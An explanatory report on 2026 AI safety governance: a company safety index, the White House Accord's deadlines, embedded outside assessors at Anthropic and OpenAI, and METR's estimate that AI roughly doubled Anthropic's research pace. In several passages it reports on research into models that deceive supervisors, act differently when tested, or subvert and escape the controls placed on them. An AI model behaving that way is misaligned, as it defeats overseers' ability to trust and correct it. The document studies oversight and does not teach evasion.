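| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
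| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F | F | D- |

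Some of the differences are too small to mean much. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C depends on 0.02 of a point. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Larger differences are more reliable. For example, Anthropic scored higher than Mistral in all six areas, so it would rank higher under any weighting.

The choice of indicators is also a problem. Under information sharing, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject the statement and still be candid about its risks. Outsiders cannot work out how much these two indicators actually affect the scores, but if a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in that area equally, the two would make up about 3% of the overall score.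 That could move a company by up to 0.14 of a point, which is more than any of the three near misses above.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The institute itself acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose so little. The Index therefore shares a weakness with the study of the 2023 pledges. Both reward a company for publishing things, and a company that publishes more is not necessarily safer.

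Its reviewers compared some statements with conduct and concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation. They judged stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. The evidence for this edition predates the newest pledge, so it does not cover how companies responded to that pledge.

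### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Five of the six had signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier pledges, did not sign the accord.

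The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
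2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord is more specific about who should check the work than the 2023 commitments were, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

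It originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, which appear below with the main questions each leaves open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
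| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers, and whether an existing team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum must be |
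| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | Whether the meeting has to take place, since the companies only "aim" to hold it |

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will check against. The standards are also internal, so a company could make the audit easier to pass by setting them low. And a company that hired its auditor on time could meet every deadline even if the audit took years.

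Outsiders will be able to read the roadmaps, because the companies have to announce them, and to confirm that an auditor exists if the company names it. But none of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee under the Accord.

### A start, or a substitute for law?

The signatories present the Accord as a first step. "This is a start," Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. The Accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Voluntary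 rules let companies try different methods before a legislature settles on one. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The December deadlines give this case some support. In September the companies promised four things without dates, and two months later they had dates for all four. That is faster progress than with the 2023 commitments, which never got dates.

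Critics reply that a company can break the Accord without penalty. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the models are very hard for outsiders to examine because they are so complex, and said that agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused them. But catching misusers would do nothing about a company that skipped its audit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

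Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology described the missing parts in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Bogen supports outside evaluation but thinks it cannot change companies' behaviour on its own. In Bogen's view, it also needs standards of measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails, a duty to fix the fault, and a clear division of responsibilities. Otherwise it could become "a checkbox exercise". The Accord provides for fixing faults, overseen by the company's own board, but the published deadlines include no date for repairs and no requirement to tell anyone outside the company.

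The record on earlier pledges mostly favours the critics. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that developers feel trapped because a company that stopped alone would lose to its competitors. He concludes that only binding standards for everyone can work. The retreat from pause pledges fits this explanation, since companies weakened the promises that would have hurt them most to keep. The Accord's first deadlines are a much milder test, because hiring an auditor and forming a team are cheap for a large developer. All six companies may well meet them, so missing one would be stronger evidence about a company than meeting it.

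### A checklist for judging a pledge

Four questions help to show how much a new pledge is worth:

1. **Is there a date for finishing?** The Seoul companies had to publish their frameworks by a particular summit, so outsiders could tell who was late. The Accord gives a date for hiring an auditor but not for completing an audit.
2. **Who is responsible?** A pledge should name a person or office that has the authority to deliver it. A promise by "the company" lets each department assume that another one is handling it. The Accord's board committee is a reasonable answer if the company says who sits on it.
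3. **What will the public see when the work is done?** The proof might be a framework, an auditor's conclusions or a report on each commitment. If the company has good reason to keep the details secret, it can still say who checked them and what that person concluded.
4. **What happens if the company fails?** It might owe a fine, lose a contract or have to postpone a release. Embarrassment counts for something, but only if the failure becomes public.

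The Accord's promise to hire an auditor would pass all four tests if a company rewrote it like this: "By 31 December the chief risk officer will publish the auditor's name and the standard it will apply. By 30 June we will publish its conclusions, and we will release no new frontier model until we have done so." A company that expected a bad audit would be reluctant to sign this version.

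## Choosing outside assessors and setting their terms

The White House Accord commits its signatories to working with independent external auditors or evaluators, but each company chooses its own and negotiates the contract. Those choices largely decide how much the public can learn from the assessment. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts have examined its work even if the assessor had a finished model for only a week and needed the company's permission to publish anything. It can announce the same thing if the assessor worked in its offices for months and was free to publish anything except trade secrets.

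### Testing, assessing and auditing

To test a finished model, an outside group gives it questions or tasks and records what it does. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave early versions to several organisations, which checked whether the model could plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people supervising it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some testers received versions without the usual safeguards, and that several could read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States revealed problems, which developers fixed before release.

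An assessment of a whole company also covers what the company does with its models. The assessor might ask who can use an unreleased model, what the model can reach on the company's network, and who responds when it misbehaves. A model can be much more dangerous if the company leaves it running unsupervised, and tests of the model alone would not show this.

An auditor checks a company against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry rule or the company's own published claims. For example, an auditor can check whether a company ran every test its safety framework requires, because the framework sets the standard, but not whether the company is safe in general. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use confidential information to check both companies' claims and their compliance.

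Few suitable standards exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on the available tests because its training taught it to pass them. METR, the nonprofit that has done most of the assessments described below, wrote in a post clarifying its role that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

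### Why assessors moved inside the companies in 2026

Outside groups used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is no longer enough. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Second, many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, argues that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

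The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the systems it uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

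Working on site helps both sides. The company can let an assessor examine a sensitive system without sending anything off its premises, and the assessor can ask nearby staff about anything odd. The company also takes a bigger risk, since a visitor may come across unrelated secrets or evidence of wrongdoing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies supervise assessors, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off site. These precautions are reasonable, but each gives the company some control over what the assessor sees.

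In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded assessors. By then the debate had shifted from whether companies should let outsiders in to what those outsiders could do inside.

### The terms that matter

A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. If an assessor examines one training run and finds nothing wrong, the company has learned little about its other runs, but a press release can easily imply that the result covers them too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected, instead of confirming that the company followed a method it chose.

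Access determines whether an assessor can check what the company says. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessor. Assessors also need to talk to staff, who know which documents are out of date and which problems were never written down.

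Payment gives an assessor a reason to be gentle even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because the assessor may hope for another contract. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and said that payment never depended on the results. Some assessors declined. Friendships and job prospects can also make assessors gentle, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between a company and the organisation that checks it, in either direction. They also want standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

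The right to publish is probably the easiest term for outsiders to check, if the company reveals the contract. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required its assessors to get written approval before publishing and classed the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit refusals to those grounds. If OpenAI refused approval, the assessor might therefore have been unable to explain why it had not published.

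Companies may also want to delay a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if the report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but a delay with no time limit would let the company block the report.

A redaction right lets the company remove embarrassing evidence from a report along with genuine secrets. Charnock and colleagues would therefore forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and have the assessor state whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. If the assessor can't say that anything is missing, readers will think an argument is weak when the evidence for it has been removed.

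Finally, someone has to be able to end the arrangement, and it matters whether the public would know it had ended. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, five of which have serious problems, and three of those five drop out quietly. The report then covers seven companies, five of them sound. A reader would conclude that about 71% of companies are sound when the true figure is 50%, even though every sentence in the report is accurate. The power to end an arrangement also matters while the arrangement continues. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff will know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice".

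### METR's pilot with four companies

METR ran its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The pilot covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

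The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain reports for approval.

METR is also direct about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have left silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its confidential information. The companies could redact or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

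METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a claim one can't defend is good practice. But the report gives readers little help in judging which of the four companies was the most careless.

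### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. That is close to the parity Charnock and colleagues recommend.

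Anthropic wants outsiders to study the evidence it can't make public and to publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Descriptions of that power differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes authority over "certain sensitive findings". The power looks broader in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing.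 It used this right to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's assessment took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and included about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens, the units of text companies use to measure use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data.

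Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. This is a fair warning about embedded work in general, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat fifteen confidential interviews the way another team can rerun a published test on a released model.

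### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject and terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols on matters such as resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI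 covers computing costs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce keeps editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because assessors moved inside companies largely to examine dangers that arise before release. Transluce will still report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and it can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

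Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

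Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can report this only if it finds the gap in the records or OpenAI confirms the story. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's two planned reports, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

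METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, and that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment written for outsiders would give them more reason to believe it.

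The table compares the three arrangements on the terms that matter most.

| Term | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Company risk assessments; the November report covered the pace of AI research | A separate, limited subject for each assessor |
| Duration | A one-month assessment period, with a repeat tentatively planned | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
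| Access | Best internal models, plus information the companies supplied | Internal tools and systems, and interviews with staff | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Payment | METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens | No payment; free tokens | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Company approval of the report | None | None | Transluce has editorial control but cannot report on internal-only models; Apollo needs confirmation of some staff statements |
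| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information |
| Right to say what was withheld | METR noted only redactions it judged highly relevant | METR can say that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Ending | A company could leave silently before approving its information | Anthropic can withdraw access, according to Gyges | Set periods for Transluce and Apollo; Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

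All three set better terms for publication than the contract terms OpenAI disclosed in 2025. Anthropic offers the broadest access, but its right to redact is at least as broad as the one companies had in the pilot. Apollo is better protected, on paper, against redactions that only spare the company embarrassment.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk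 to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

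Ahmad's statement may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the criticism. An assessor can have deep access to a few systems without anything like an employee's access to the company. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to belittle it, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague about work, even if, as OpenAI could argue, most of them can't see everything either.

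On the published terms, OpenAI had not kept Altman's September promise by November, though it still may. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them and the partners are credible, but notes that the company presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, because it requires an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify what access it must have. Transluce's follow-up in 2027 should show whether the pilots were a first step. Altman's promise will look more like a slogan if OpenAI still chooses which employees an assessor may speak to.

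### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can judge how much confidence an assessment deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company, including its decision-making and internal use of AI.

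Level 1 was the best that anyone in the industry had achieved when the paper appeared, and the authors recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 go further, and at Level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors call for more research and for trials at the leading companies to make Levels 3 and 4 feasible.

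The scale predates all three arrangements, so placing them on it takes some judgement. METR's pilot falls between Levels 1 and 2. It looked at companies instead of individual models and used a wide range of confidential information, but the companies supplied much of it. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to Level 2, because METR's staff can search internal systems for evidence themselves. However, the team is small and is studying how fast research is moving, so it hasn't assessed the whole company.

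OpenAI's agreements are harder to place on the scale. Apollo, METR and Transluce will see more than an ordinary tester would at Level 1, but each covers a limited subject and OpenAI controls much of their access. Four separate assessments don't amount to Level 2 unless someone combines the findings and checks what none of them covered. Goodfire's work barely fits the scale, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers.

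None of these assessors could rule out a determined attempt to deceive them. The scale measures only how thoroughly someone checked, so a company could reach Level 2 and still fail the assessment.

### How independent is METR?

METR is the only organisation to appear in all three arrangements, so its independence matters a great deal. Gyges argues that it has little. Gyges first cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

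Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which could be worth millions of dollars. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

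These objections differ in strength. The suspicion about RAND is speculative, and an indirect grant gives Anthropic no obvious way to punish METR for a critical report. The tokens are a more direct benefit, although METR can't pay salaries with them and needs some computing power to analyse a company's records. A company could answer this objection by publishing the value of what it gave or by letting a third party pay. The social ties are harder to remove because people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked or studied alongside the people who build them. A strict rule against such ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

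METR's small size is another problem. METR has about 35 staff in total, according to Gyges, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six assessors can investigate a few questions properly, but they can't monitor a company that large, and METR has now taken on work at OpenAI too.

The main evidence in METR's favour is what it has published. It volunteered information about its social ties, explained how its relationships had influenced the pilot, and told readers that Anthropic had withheld important evidence. An organisation that cared only about pleasing its hosts would have had reason to leave this out. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and one reader commented on METR's summary of the pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

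### Bank examiners and financial auditors

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them for being difficult. If they find serious wrongdoing, the people responsible may go to prison. METR can publish a critical report, subject to redactions, but it can't make Anthropic do anything.

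An embedded assessor resembles a resident bank examiner more in daily work than in authority. Both can follow a problem over months and learn which explanations to distrust. The public may learn more from METR, since US bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. But outsiders can tolerate that secrecy because the examiner's agency can act on what it finds. With METR, they depend almost entirely on what it is free to publish.

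Financial auditors are a closer match in some ways. They are private organisations that companies choose, and they usually take the company's money, which METR refuses to do. Their work is credible despite the fee mostly because they must follow accounting standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest, and because regulators can punish a bad auditor. AI assessors have almost no equivalent standards, rules or regulators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an assessor's accreditation.

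Companies could fix some of these weaknesses now by changing their contracts. A developer could agree to a minimum term, give up the right to dismiss an assessor over its findings, and let the assessor announce and explain any early exit. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors also be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a company's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency if nobody inside the company acts.

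## When the evidence is secret: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the version of a risk report that the developer decides to publish. In 2026 Anthropic let METR read both the published and unpublished versions of one report and then study the records behind it. The published version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered, among other dangers, the possibility that AI would take over the work of improving AI. By then Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

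### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The number 2 matters because a doubled pace of progress can put Anthropic past its automated-research threshold, on which its promises to delay depend.

Anthropic was less certain in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

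METR used figures in the private report to calculate for itself the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, a measurement that tends to move before the thing it predicts. The result was 1.97, meaning that a year brings as much progress as would otherwise take 1.97 years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers without the private report can't repeat the calculation.

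Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97, and they couldn't have known that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

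METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost three months after Anthropic's version came out.

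### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic without payment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of one person working for roughly half a year. It interviewed staff and saw figures on headcount, computing power and the different stages of training. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own studies of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

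Data on the unreleased models was especially useful to METR because a model can help Anthropic's researchers for months before the public hears of it, and the company may never release it. METR could place such a model on a timeline by the date most employees got access to it. But METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

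Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check, which METR never completed, might have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's account of its priorities. Anthropic had published new data on safety spending in September, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026).

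### What "twice as fast" means

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising. The estimate applies only to tasks specified well enough for a computer or another model to grade, such as fixing a program until it passes a set of tests. METR doesn't know how far the gains extend to less well-specified problems, such as deciding which research question deserves a year's work.

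Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, which means that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated measurements. But this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not any doubt about which models belong in the comparison or whether the index measures ability well.

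Those doubts are large because combining easy and hard tests into a single scale requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Stretching the top of the scale, where the newest models score, makes recent progress look faster, and compressing it makes that progress look slower. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9. It said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

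METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. But models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so the scores may miss some of the improvement.

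The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models undermine that argument, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think they didn't just find what they were looking for. Still, the published numbers alone are good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it doubled.

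### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. This is a share of the increase, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1 and other causes, such as hiring, for 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

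Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the acceleration. One researcher said that with AI's help the staff now tried far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because they took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may all fail.

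The share of the speedup due to AI affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy compares the actual pace with the pace expected without much help from AI. If the contributions simply add up, a total pace of 2 with 80% of the speedup due to AI implies a pace of 1.2 without it, so AI would be multiplying progress by about 1.7. With a total pace of 2.8 and the same share, the multiple would be about 2.1. METR's estimates are loose enough to allow both results, although the threshold is a factor of 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

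### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence that had persuaded it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, details of forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the company's methods were improving, apart from any increase in computing power). METR said it couldn't even describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

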